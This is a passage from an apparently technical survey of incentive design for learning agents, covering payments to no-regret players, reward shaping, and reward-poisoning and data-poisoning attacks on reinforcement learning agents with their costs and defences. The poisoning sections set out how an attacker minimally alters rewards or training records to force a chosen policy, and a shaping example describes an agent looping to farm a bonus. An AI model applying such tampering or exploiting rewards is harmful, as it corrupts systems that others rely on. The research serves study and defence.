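No fixed total is enough to guarantee that players with vanishing average regret settle on cooperation. Take the coordination version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a lone defector gets 2 instead of 5. Suppose both players defect whenever mutual defection is still an equilibrium after the designer's offers. To stop it from being an equilibrium, the designer must offer a lone cooperator more than 1. In those rounds, one player cooperates alone and collects the money. A designer with a total of 100 can pay for this fewer than 100 times, and in all other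 rounds the players defect without any regret. Their average regret therefore goes to zero, but they never settle on cooperation. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a similar coordination game. These players are contrived, and real learning algorithms may be easier to steer. The argument only rules out a guarantee that assumes nothing about the players beyond vanishing average regret.

The average payment per round can still approach zero. The designer starts with the promises that make an equilibrium dominant for free, which reward a player for keeping to the target when somebody else doesn't. Under these promises, another action may give the same payoff as the target action, and a no-regret learner can keep playing that other action forever. So the designer adds a small bonus α in every round for choosing the target action.

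With payoffs between 0 and 1, the target action is now better by at least α, so a player with regret R departs from it at most R/α times. The designer pays up to αT in bonuses, plus at most 1 to each player for every round in which somebody else departs. A smaller bonus costs less but allows more departures. If regret grows like √T, the best bonus is proportional to T^(−1/4). Both the average payment and the share of rounds away from the target then shrink like T^(−1/4).

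The bonus is unnecessary if the target is a strict equilibrium. In the coordination game above, cooperating is already better by 1 against a cooperator, and promising 2 to a lone cooperator makes it better by 1 against a defector too. Defecting then lowers a player's payoff by at least 1, and the designer pays only when exactly one player defects. The average payment shrinks like T^(−1/2), as in Ma and colleagues' redesign.

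### Games with several moves

In a game such as poker, a strategy specifies what a player would do in every situation, but a single round shows only what the player did in the situations that came up. So it matters whether the designer sees the players' complete strategies, for instance because they submit programs, or only their moves. What the players see matters less, because it is enough for them to see their own results as long as their regret stays within the assumed bound.

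A designer who sees players' complete strategies can do as well as in a game with one move. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the designer compensates each player when others depart from the target, so that each player has the same incentives as if all the others had followed it. A small bonus again breaks ties, and no single payment needs to exceed a fixed limit.

If the designer sees only the moves, no fixed limit on single payments is enough for all games. The proof uses a version of the stag hunt, in which hunting a stag pays only if everybody does it. With n players there are n + 1 equally likely cases:

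- In n of them, one particular player chooses alone, and gets 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag.
- In the remaining case, the players choose in turn, beginning with a random one. The first to choose hare ends the game with nothing for anybody. If all choose stag, each gets 1.

The players don't know which case they are in. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose stag, but everyone choosing hare is also an equilibrium.

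Suppose all the players choose hare. The designer could reward a player who chooses stag when choosing alone, but that situation would arise just as often after everyone had switched to stag, so the payments would never stop. The designer could instead reward a player who opens the sequence with stag when the next player chooses hare, a situation that disappears once everyone chooses stag. But this situation is n times rarer than choosing alone, so the reward must be more than n/2 to make up for the lost 1/2. Whatever the limit on payments, the designer fails if the game has enough players.

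Steering is still possible if the limit can grow with the number of rounds, T. The designer pays everyone a small bonus when all follow the target, and a large sum to those who followed it when somebody else didn't. With a limit that grows like T^(1/8), the average payment and the share of rounds away from the target shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/8). Halving this bound takes 256 times as many rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, learners using CFR+, a no-regret algorithm for games like poker, did much better than the bound. In most of the games, they reached the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds with a limit of 8 or less.

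Payments alone can't steer all no-regret learners to a mixed equilibrium, because the players may settle on a pure equilibrium whenever the current payments allow one. The designer can solve this by giving players private recommendations, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme for correlated equilibria. Following the recommendations is then a pure equilibrium of a larger game, and the designer can steer the players to it.

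### Targets that need a payment in every round

Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025), in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, find games in which vanishing payments are not enough, even with one move per player. Two players decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A player who doesn't invest gets 0, and one who invests alone gets a positive amount z. If both invest, each gets z plus an amount that is positive in good conditions and negative in bad ones. The designer knows the conditions, can send the players signals about them, and wants both to invest every time.

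Suppose that z is 0.2, good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the extra amount is 0.1 in good conditions and −0.9 in bad ones. When both players invest, each gets 0.3 in good conditions and −0.7 in bad ones, an average of −0.2. No signal can change this average if the players are to invest regardless of the signal. Never investing would earn 0, so a player who always invests has a regret of 0.2 per round unless the designer pays at least that much.

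The same argument works for any game and any target z. A no-regret learner who almost always plays the target earns, on average, the target payoff plus the designer's payments. Since payments are never negative, constantly playing another action x_i against the others' target actions would have earned at least U_i(x_i, z₋ᵢ). In the long run, therefore,

average payment to player i ≥ max over x_i of [U_i(x_i, z₋ᵢ) − U_i(z)].

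The sum of this over the players is Monderer and Tennenholtz's price for a single target, which the designer now has to pay in every round.

The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues therefore comes from their assumption that the target is an equilibrium, where the price is zero. Yorulmaz and colleagues allow any target. Ma and colleagues also allow any target but avoid the price by using fines.

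| | What the designer can do | Possible targets | Average cost in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Reward and fine | Any combination of actions | Zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward only | Existing equilibria | Zero |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | Reward only | Any combination of actions | Sometimes positive |

Yorulmaz and colleagues suggest paying players enough to make investing worthwhile even in bad conditions. In the example, that would be just over 0.7. A designer who reveals nothing about the conditions needs to pay only slightly more than 0.2, because the players then respond to the average.

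They also let the players respond to the designer's signalling policy before the first round, so that learning starts closer to the target. This improves the bound on departures by a constant factor but doesn't change its rate. In simulations, players with this head start reached the target faster. However, investing was already the better action on average under the payoffs and uninformative signals used, so the simulations test how fast players learn, not whether payments are needed.

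### Players who keep making mistakes

No-regret learners eventually stop making costly mistakes. Real people may not. The quantal-response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that players err at random but make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its most common form, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff. With two actions, the probability of choosing the one that is better by g is

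1 / (1 + exp(−λg)).

If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player's choices approach a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players respond this way to the probabilities with which the others actually choose their actions.

The margin ε, which could be as small as the designer liked for perfectly rational players, now determines how often they choose the target. With λ = 1, the running Prisoner's Dilemma gives:

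| Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | L1 norm of the change | Each player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 73% |
| 0.06 | 3.94 | 17.8 | 95% |

The second row is the coordination version, in which mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium, yet the players cooperate no more than half the time. In the third row cooperation is dominant by 1, and in the fourth by 2.94. No finite change in payoffs brings cooperation to 100%. This gradual response fits Charness and colleagues' experiments, in which players cooperated more when they strictly preferred to than when they were indifferent.

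The designer's costs don't fade either. In the fourth row, exactly one player defects in 9.5% of rounds, and the payoff changes at that outcome add up to 8.9, so the average cost by Ma and colleagues' measure stays at 0.84 per round. EXP3.P, by contrast, applies a similar exponential formula to estimated total payoffs. The gap between these totals widens with every round, so mistakes become rarer even if the margin stays the same.

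All of this depends on λ, which a designer has to estimate from players' behaviour. Multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so an estimate from a game with small stakes may not carry over to one with large stakes.

### A designer who doesn't know the payoffs

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the original payoffs. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, drop this assumption for games in which players choose quantities, such as how much electricity to use. The designer announces a charge or subsidy per unit, watches how the players respond, and infers their preferences.

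Take a single household that can use between 0 and 3 units of electricity at peak times. Using x units has a net cost to it of x² − 4x, which is lowest at x = 2. The planner wants the household to use 1 unit but knows only that its marginal cost has the form a + bx. With a tax of p per unit, the household chooses x so that

a + bx + p = 0.

Without a tax the household uses 2 units, and with a tax of 1 it uses 1.5. These two observations give a + 2b = 0 and a + 1.5b = −1, so a is −4 and b is 2. A tax of 2 therefore leads the household to use 1 unit. The planner would have learned much less from a tax of 5 or 6, since the household uses nothing in either case. This is why the method ignores responses at the edge of the range.

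If the planner charges 2(x − 1), the household pays for use above the target of 1 unit, receives money for use below it, and pays nothing at exactly 1 unit. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that a straight-line charge of this kind is at least as low, at every action, as any other convex charge that depends only on the player's own action and leads to the same action and payment at the target.

With several players, each one's marginal cost can depend on everyone's actions, and there are more coefficients to estimate. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that these marginal costs are polynomials and that every set of charges leads to a unique equilibrium. The records of the charges may also contain random errors, so the planner fits the coefficients by least squares. In each round t, the planner

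1. checks whether the data so far contain enough information, compared with a threshold that grows like √t × log t,
2. if they don't, draws random charges, observes the responses and updates the estimates, and
3. if they do, sets the charges that would lead to the target if the estimates were correct.

The random charges are necessary because a planner who always used the current best guess might keep seeing nearly the same response and never discover that the guess was wrong. But the planner needs them less and less often. The number of rounds with random charges grows in proportion to √t × log t, where t is the total number of rounds so far. If the constant of proportionality is 1, that is about 900 of the first 10,000 rounds and 14,000 of the first million.

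The guarantee bounds the planner's regret, not the players'. This regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference between the social cost and its minimum. Each probing round adds a limited amount, so together they add at most a multiple of √t × log t. In the other rounds, the squared difference is at most proportional to the squared error of the estimates, which shrinks like 1/√t, so these rounds add at most a multiple of √t. With probability 1, the total therefore grows no faster than √t × log t, and the average per round goes to zero. The sum of the unsquared differences, which measures the actual excess cost, could grow faster, roughly like t^(3/4), but still slower than t.

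Random changes in the players' own costs are harder to deal with than errors in the records, because they affect the responses the planner learns from. Ordinary least squares would then be biased even with unlimited data. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore have the planner announce each probing charge three times. The planner combines two of the responses so that their independent errors cancel out on average, and uses the third to check that the players are far enough from the edge. The rates stay the same.

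Simulations with three players matched the predicted rates. In another test, the true costs contained sines and cosines, which the planner approximated with polynomials. The charges settled close to the right ones, with a small permanent error, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the planner models the costs. The method also assumes that the players reach the new equilibrium in every round. If they were still learning, the planner could mistake their experiments for preferences.

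### One network for many games

A designer who has to adjust thousands of games may not want to solve each one separately. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a neural network that takes a game as input and returns the changes to it. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how people will play the changed game. Because this prediction varies smoothly with the payoffs, they can calculate how each payoff change affects the result and adjust the first network accordingly. Nash equilibria can jump or disappear when payoffs change slightly, so the second network predicts a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, specifically the most random of the many that exist.

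For each task, a single network handles two-player games with two to 16 actions each. In one task the players send jobs to machines, and the designer taxes their choices so that the last machine finishes sooner, while keeping the taxes small. A typical job takes about one unit of time. By the predictions of the network that estimates correlated equilibria, the taxes saved 0.34 units on average and did no harm in 88% of games. When Thoma and colleagues calculated the equilibria with an exact solver, the saving was only 0.10 units and the taxes did no harm in 57% of games. The network that sets the taxes had probably learned to exploit errors in the predicting network. Thoma and colleagues suggest continuing to train the predicting network on the games that the tax-setting network produces.

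## Reward shaping and reward poisoning in sequential decisions

A learner in a repeated game faces the same choices in every round. In many other problems, an action determines which choices come next, as when a robot moves to another room. In these problems, a designer who changes one reward also changes the appeal of every earlier action that leads to it.

### A robot with three places to go

The standard model of such a problem for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s′|s, a) that this leads to state s′. A policy names an action for every state. The agent wants the highest discounted sum of rewards,

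r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum from that state onwards. As in a Markov game, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, which is now multiplied by γ.

Consider a robot that can charge at a dock or serve customers in a shop, with a corridor between the two. Its moves always succeed, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

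| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Stay | Dock | 0.8 |
| Dock | Leave | Corridor | 0 |
| Corridor | Go back | Dock | 0 |
| Corridor | Go on | Shop | 0 |
| Shop | Stay | Shop | 1 |
| Shop | Leave | Corridor | 0 |

Staying in the shop forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Going there is therefore worth 9 from the corridor and 8.1 from the dock. Staying at the dock forever is worth 8, so the best policy is to go to the shop and stay there.

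### Bonuses that never change the best policy

The robot earns nothing on the way to the shop, so if it learns by trial and error, it may take a long time to discover that the trip is worthwhile. Reward shaping means adding bonuses that guide the agent while it learns. But the agent may learn to pursue the bonuses instead of the original goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids this danger in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

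F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. They proved that such a bonus never changes which policies are best. The short proof below follows Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

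because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value of every policy therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), an amount that depends only on where the agent starts. All policies keep their order, and the gaps between them stay the same. The principle is the same as in a game where a designer adds an amount that depends only on the opponent's action.

After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends after finitely many steps, that term may not be zero, so the designer should give every final state a potential of zero.

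The ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy, which in the example is 8.1 at the dock, 9 in the corridor and 10 in the shop. With the bonus included, the best action in each state then yields 0, while the others yield −0.01 at the dock, −1.71 in the corridor and −1.9 in the shop. The robot can therefore find the best policy by looking only one step ahead. A designer who knew the ideal potentials would not need the robot to learn, but a rough guess at them may also speed up learning.

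Other reward changes can be harmless too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task. One example is a fine for going from the corridor back to the dock, which the best policy never does. But this fine is harmless only because of the task's particular rewards and moves, whereas a designer can use a potential without knowing either.

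### A bonus that creates a loop

Suppose the designer instead pays the robot a bonus of 2 for leaving the dock, because that is the first step towards the shop. The robot can now leave the dock, go back and leave again, collecting the bonus every second step. This is worth

2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2/0.19 ≈ 10.53,

while going straight to the shop is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1. The best policy for a robot that starts at the dock is now to shuttle between dock and corridor forever. Any bonus above 1.9 has this effect.

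A potential prevents the loop by penalizing the return to the dock. With a potential of 0 at the dock and 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 in the corridor, the robot still gains 2 for leaving the dock but loses 2.22 for returning. The return comes one step later, so discounting reduces that loss to 2 and the round trip adds nothing to the robot's total reward. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this kind of loop in a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. Their agent was supposed to learn to ride towards a goal, but it rode in a loop to collect the same bonus repeatedly.

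### Shaping several agents

Devlin and Kudenko extend the theorem to several agents acting in the same environment. If the other agents' policies are fixed, a potential-based bonus changes the value of each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. Since this is true for every agent, the Nash equilibria also stay the same, even if only some agents receive bonuses or each has a different potential.

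But the bonuses can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In Q-learning, a standard method, an agent updates its estimates of each action's value after every step. Devlin and Kudenko prove that giving such an agent a potential-based bonus has exactly the same effect on its learning as raising its initial estimate of every action's value in each state s by Φ(s). The bonus therefore affects what the agent tries first, and so what all the others experience.

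A coordination task with two agents illustrates this. The first agent chooses between a safe path, which has a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky path, the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't.

| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Agents coordinate on 10 in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours coordination | Agents coordinate in 100% of runs |
| Potential that favours mismatched actions | Agents settle on the safe path |
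| Large bonus for mismatched actions, not based on a potential | Agents learn to mismatch |

The misleading potential kept the agents away from the best equilibrium, but even it could not make them settle on mismatched actions, because that outcome isn't an equilibrium.

Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, consider potential-based bonuses too unreliable for reaching better equilibria, so they change the equilibria themselves. Their designer proposes incentives, simulates how learning agents respond, and uses the result to choose the next proposal. They apply the method to a logistics problem with 2,000 agents. The theory assumes a Markov potential game, in which a single function (unrelated to Φ) changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any agent who switches policy. The designer has to restrict the form of the incentives to preserve this property, although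 Mguni and colleagues argue that any incentives added to the rewards preserve it. For example, adding the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors to a game in which every payoff is 0 produces a game with no pure equilibrium, while a finite potential game always has one.

### Reversing the best policy at least cost

Now suppose that the designer wants the robot to stay at the dock, and still to go on from the corridor and stay in the shop if it ever finds itself there. Under this target policy, the dock is worth 8, but leaving it is worth 8.1. The shortfall is only 0.1, and the designer can close it in several ways:

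| Change to the rewards | L1 norm | Max norm | Robot at the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus from a potential of 100 at the dock and 0 elsewhere | 200 | 100 | Leaves, as before |
| Lower the reward for leaving the dock by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Stays |
| Raise the reward for staying at the dock by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Stays |
| Raise that reward by 0.005 and lower those for leaving the dock, going on and staying in the shop by 0.005 each | 0.02 | 0.005 | Stays |

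(The last three changes are limits, and a small margin breaks the tie.)

The bonus in the first row subtracts 100 from the robot's reward for leaving the dock and 10 for every step it stays there. The deductions for staying also add up to 100 over time, so leaving is still better by 0.1. Doubling the potential doubles the change in every norm but doesn't affect the best policy. The change in the third row is 20,000 times smaller in the L1 norm, but it reverses the robot's choice. This works because the robot collects the extra 0.01 in every step, which adds up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 over time. Behaviour depends on whether a change in rewards widens or narrows the gaps between policies, and a norm measures only the size of the change.

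The third and fourth rows show the smallest possible changes in the L1 and max norms. If d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄ are the changes to the rewards for staying at the dock, leaving it, going on and staying in the shop, the designer needs

10d₁ − d₂ − 0.9d₃ − 8.1d₄ ≥ 0.1.

This is a single linear inequality, like the comparison of two payoffs in a table, so the minimum change is again the shortfall divided by the dual norm of the coefficients. For the L1 norm, the divisor is the largest absolute coefficient, 10, and for the max norm, it is the sum of the absolute coefficients, 20.

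Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study the general problem. Their designer is an attacker who tampers with an agent's rewards during training, which is called reward poisoning. The attacker solves

minimise ‖R − R̄‖ subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π.

Here R̄ contains the original rewards, R contains the new ones, and ρ(π) is the long-run average reward per step of policy π. The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, but the attacker needs to check only those that differ from the target in a single state. If none of these has an average reward within ε of the target's, no other policy does. In the robot's case, the attacker needs to check only three of the seven other policies. The new rewards enter the constraints linearly, so the problem is convex, and it always has a solution.

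The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), also covers discounted rewards. The score ρ is then (1 − γ) times the policy's value, averaged over the starting states. Even a small margin in this score can require a large change in reward. If the robot is equally likely to start in each state, the policy of leaving the dock scores 0.9033 and the target 0.9. For a margin of 0.01, the reward for leaving must fall by 0.4 instead of 0.1, because the robot leaves the dock at most once and only if it starts there. Rival policies that differ from the target only in rarely visited states need the largest changes.

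Rakhsha and colleagues also bound the cost. Let χ(s, a) be the amount by which the attacker would have to lower the reward for action a in state s to beat the rival that deviates there, or zero if the target already wins. With average rewards,

(α/2) × (largest χ) ≤ ‖R − R̄‖ ≤ ‖χ‖,

where the outer norms are of the same kind, such as L1 or max. The upper bound comes from lowering every undesired action's reward by its χ. The number α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two actions, including actions taken in different states. It is 1 only if these probabilities are the same for every state and action, and 0 if some two actions can never lead to the same state, as in the example. With α = 0 the lower bound is useless, but with discounting the factor is never below (1 − γ)/2. The reason is simple: if no reward changes by more than t, the value of any course of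 action changes by at most t/(1 − γ), so the gap between two of them changes by at most 2t/(1 − γ). For the robot, the bound is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which the change in the last row of the table attains exactly.

The smallest change to the rewards may add up to a large cost over time. Raising the reward for staying at the dock by 0.01 costs the designer 0.01 in every step, while lowering the reward for leaving costs nothing once the robot stays. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with four states. Unrestricted changes to the rewards could be much smaller than changes for the undesired actions alone. But against an agent that was still learning, the attacker's total cost grew in proportion to time with unrestricted changes, whereas the average cost per step went to zero when only the rewards for undesired actions were changed.

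An attacker could instead change where actions lead, rather than the rewards they give. This is not always possible, for instance when all rewards are equal. In the four-state simulations, it failed for margins above 0.85, while changing rewards worked for every margin tested.

### Policy teaching with a limited budget

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers a friendlier designer, such as a teacher who hands out gold stars. This designer can't punish, has a limited budget, and attaches rewards to states, not actions. The robot therefore collects one reward at the dock even if it leaves, so the designer must give slightly more than 0.0111 per step, instead of 0.01, to keep it there.

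In a game, a designer can get a player to follow the target by promising a payment that is made only if another player deviates, so nothing is paid when everyone follows the target. This doesn't work with a single agent, because it receives every reward on the path it takes, and a reward off the target path only gives it a reason to deviate. The designer must therefore add rewards on the target path that total at least what the agent could gain by deviating, which is 0.1 for the robot.

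Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) show in *Policy teaching through reward function learning* that a linear program finds suitable payments if the designer already knows which policy they want. Zhang and Parkes's designer instead wants the most valuable policy that the budget can buy, and finding it is NP-hard. They prove this with an agent who passes n items and may take or leave each one. Taking item i costs the agent cᵢ and is worth vᵢ to the designer, who must pay cᵢ to have the agent take it. Choosing the best items within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes solve moderately sized cases with a mixed-integer program.

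They also consider a designer who doesn't know the agent's rewards. The designer guesses rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour, offers the payments that would work if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. An unexpected response rules out the guess and usually many other possibilities. In tests with up to 20 states and five actions, the designer needed very few rounds. The method assumes that the agent doesn't plan ahead for future offers, so an agent who feigns reluctance to get larger payments later would defeat it.

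### Poisoned training data for several agents

Agents often learn only from records of past play, and an attacker can then steer them by falsifying the recorded rewards. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make a chosen action strictly dominant for every agent with the least total change to the records, measured by the L1 norm. As with payoff tables, the attacker can find this change by solving a linear program.

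Suppose two agents learn the running Prisoner's Dilemma from 100 records of each outcome and estimate each payoff by its average. Shifting an average by 1 takes a total change of 100 across the records, so making cooperation dominant for both agents takes 600 in the limit, compared with 6 when the attacker changes the payoff table directly. If the agents also allow for an error of up to 0.1 in each average, the attacker must make cooperation better by a further 0.2 in each of the four comparisons, which raises the total to 680. When one of the two outcomes in a comparison has few records, the attacker can make the total change much smaller by falsifying those records instead of the other outcome's.

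The attacker needs some records of every combination of actions. If a combination has no records, the attacker has nothing to falsify for it, and Wu and colleagues prove that some learners then escape the attack.

They also show that attacking each agent separately can be wasteful. In their example, an agent's first action gives a reward of 3 or 1, depending on what the other agent does, and its second gives 2 or 0 in the same two cases. The first action is dominant, so an attacker who wants the agent to choose it doesn't need to change any rewards. But if the data show only the agent's own actions and rewards, the second action can look better when the first mostly gave 1 and the second mostly gave 2. An attacker who treats the agent as if it were alone would then change rewards unnecessarily.

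*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) gives a linear program for altering the records so that the agents infer a game in which the target is the unique equilibrium but need not be dominant.

### Guarantees against poisoning

Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for several agents who learn from poisoned records. Using medians instead of averages would limit the effect of a few wildly false records, but it would make the attack easier for someone with an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes. For example, if all 100 records of an outcome show the same reward, an attacker can shift their median by 1 by changing 51 of them by 1 each, for a total change of 51. Shifting their average by 1 takes a total change of 100.

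If a max-norm limit keeps every reward within Δ of its true value, a single agent that follows the best policy for the false rewards loses at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) compared with the truly best policy. The reasoning is the same as for the lower bound on cost. The robot's loss again equals the bound. With Δ = 0.005 the bound is 0.1, and the robot that stays at the dock gets 8 instead of 8.1. An attacker who can change each reward only slightly can therefore reverse only choices that matter little to the agent, though these may matter a great deal to other people, such as the shop's customers.

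Some agents cannot be steered to certain targets by false rewards, even if they have no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of features describes each state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. For example, a program might choose a price of 1, 2 or 3 and estimate its reward as a straight-line function of the price. Its estimate for 2 is always halfway between its estimates for 1 and 3, so false rewards can never make 2 look strictly best, though they can make 3 look best.

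Their general test is a convex program. It searches for false rewards that fit the features, leave the rewards along the target policy unchanged, and make the target action better than every other action by the largest possible margin in every state the target policy visits. If this margin is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner at an average cost that goes to zero. If not, the total cost of a successful attack grows linearly with the number of training episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no protection.

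Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a two-legged running robot, a car in a valley and a pendulum. They first trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. Between 97% and 100% of attacks succeeded in the cases the test classed as vulnerable, while 88% to 93% failed in the cases it classed as robust.

The test is informative, but a robust result does not guarantee complete protection, because it applies to only one target and depends on the learned features as much as on the task. The same task tested as vulnerable after some training runs and robust after others. Developers might be able to choose features that resist the targets they fear most, but they would have to know those targets in advance.

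### Rewards that depend on the past

The designer can also let a reward depend on what happened earlier. A reward machine does this with a finite set of internal states, which it updates as the game proceeds. The payment depends on both the machine's state and the game's. In *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, Najib and Perelli (2024) use such machines to improve a designer's average payoff, net of payments.

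In one example, a robot should carry goods from t to m. It can go through corridor l or corridor r, which is under maintenance, and it can turn back to t from either. From m it always returns to t. The designer gets 1 whenever the robot is in l and 2 whenever it reaches m. Without payments the robot is indifferent, and at worst it moves back and forth between t and r, which gives the designer 0. A reward machine pays the robot 1 at m, but only if it came through l. The robot then repeats the route t, l, m, and the designer gets an average of (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per step.

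Najib and Perelli conclude that this incentive needs memory, but that is true only because payments in their model are whole numbers. If payments could be fractions, the designer could pay 0.1 at m and 0.05 in l, whatever happened before. The robot would get 0.05 per step from the desired route, 0.033 from the route through r and 0.025 from going back and forth between t and l. It would choose the desired route, and the designer would get 0.95 per step.

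Memory is necessary if the desired behaviour depends on the past. Suppose the designer wants the robot to alternate between the two corridors to spread the wear. With fixed rewards in each place, alternating earns the average of the two routes' rewards, so always taking the route with the higher reward is at least as good. A reward machine can store the last route and give a reward only when the robot switches.

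Finding a good machine for several players is hard. Najib and Perelli consider an optimistic designer, who looks at the best equilibrium, and a pessimistic one, who looks at the worst. For either designer, deciding whether some machine within a given budget raises the designer's payoff by more than a given amount is NP-hard or coNP-hard. (A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as proving that NP puzzles have no solution.) Achieving the best possible payoff may require unlimited memory, so their method aims to get as close to it as the designer wishes with a finite machine.
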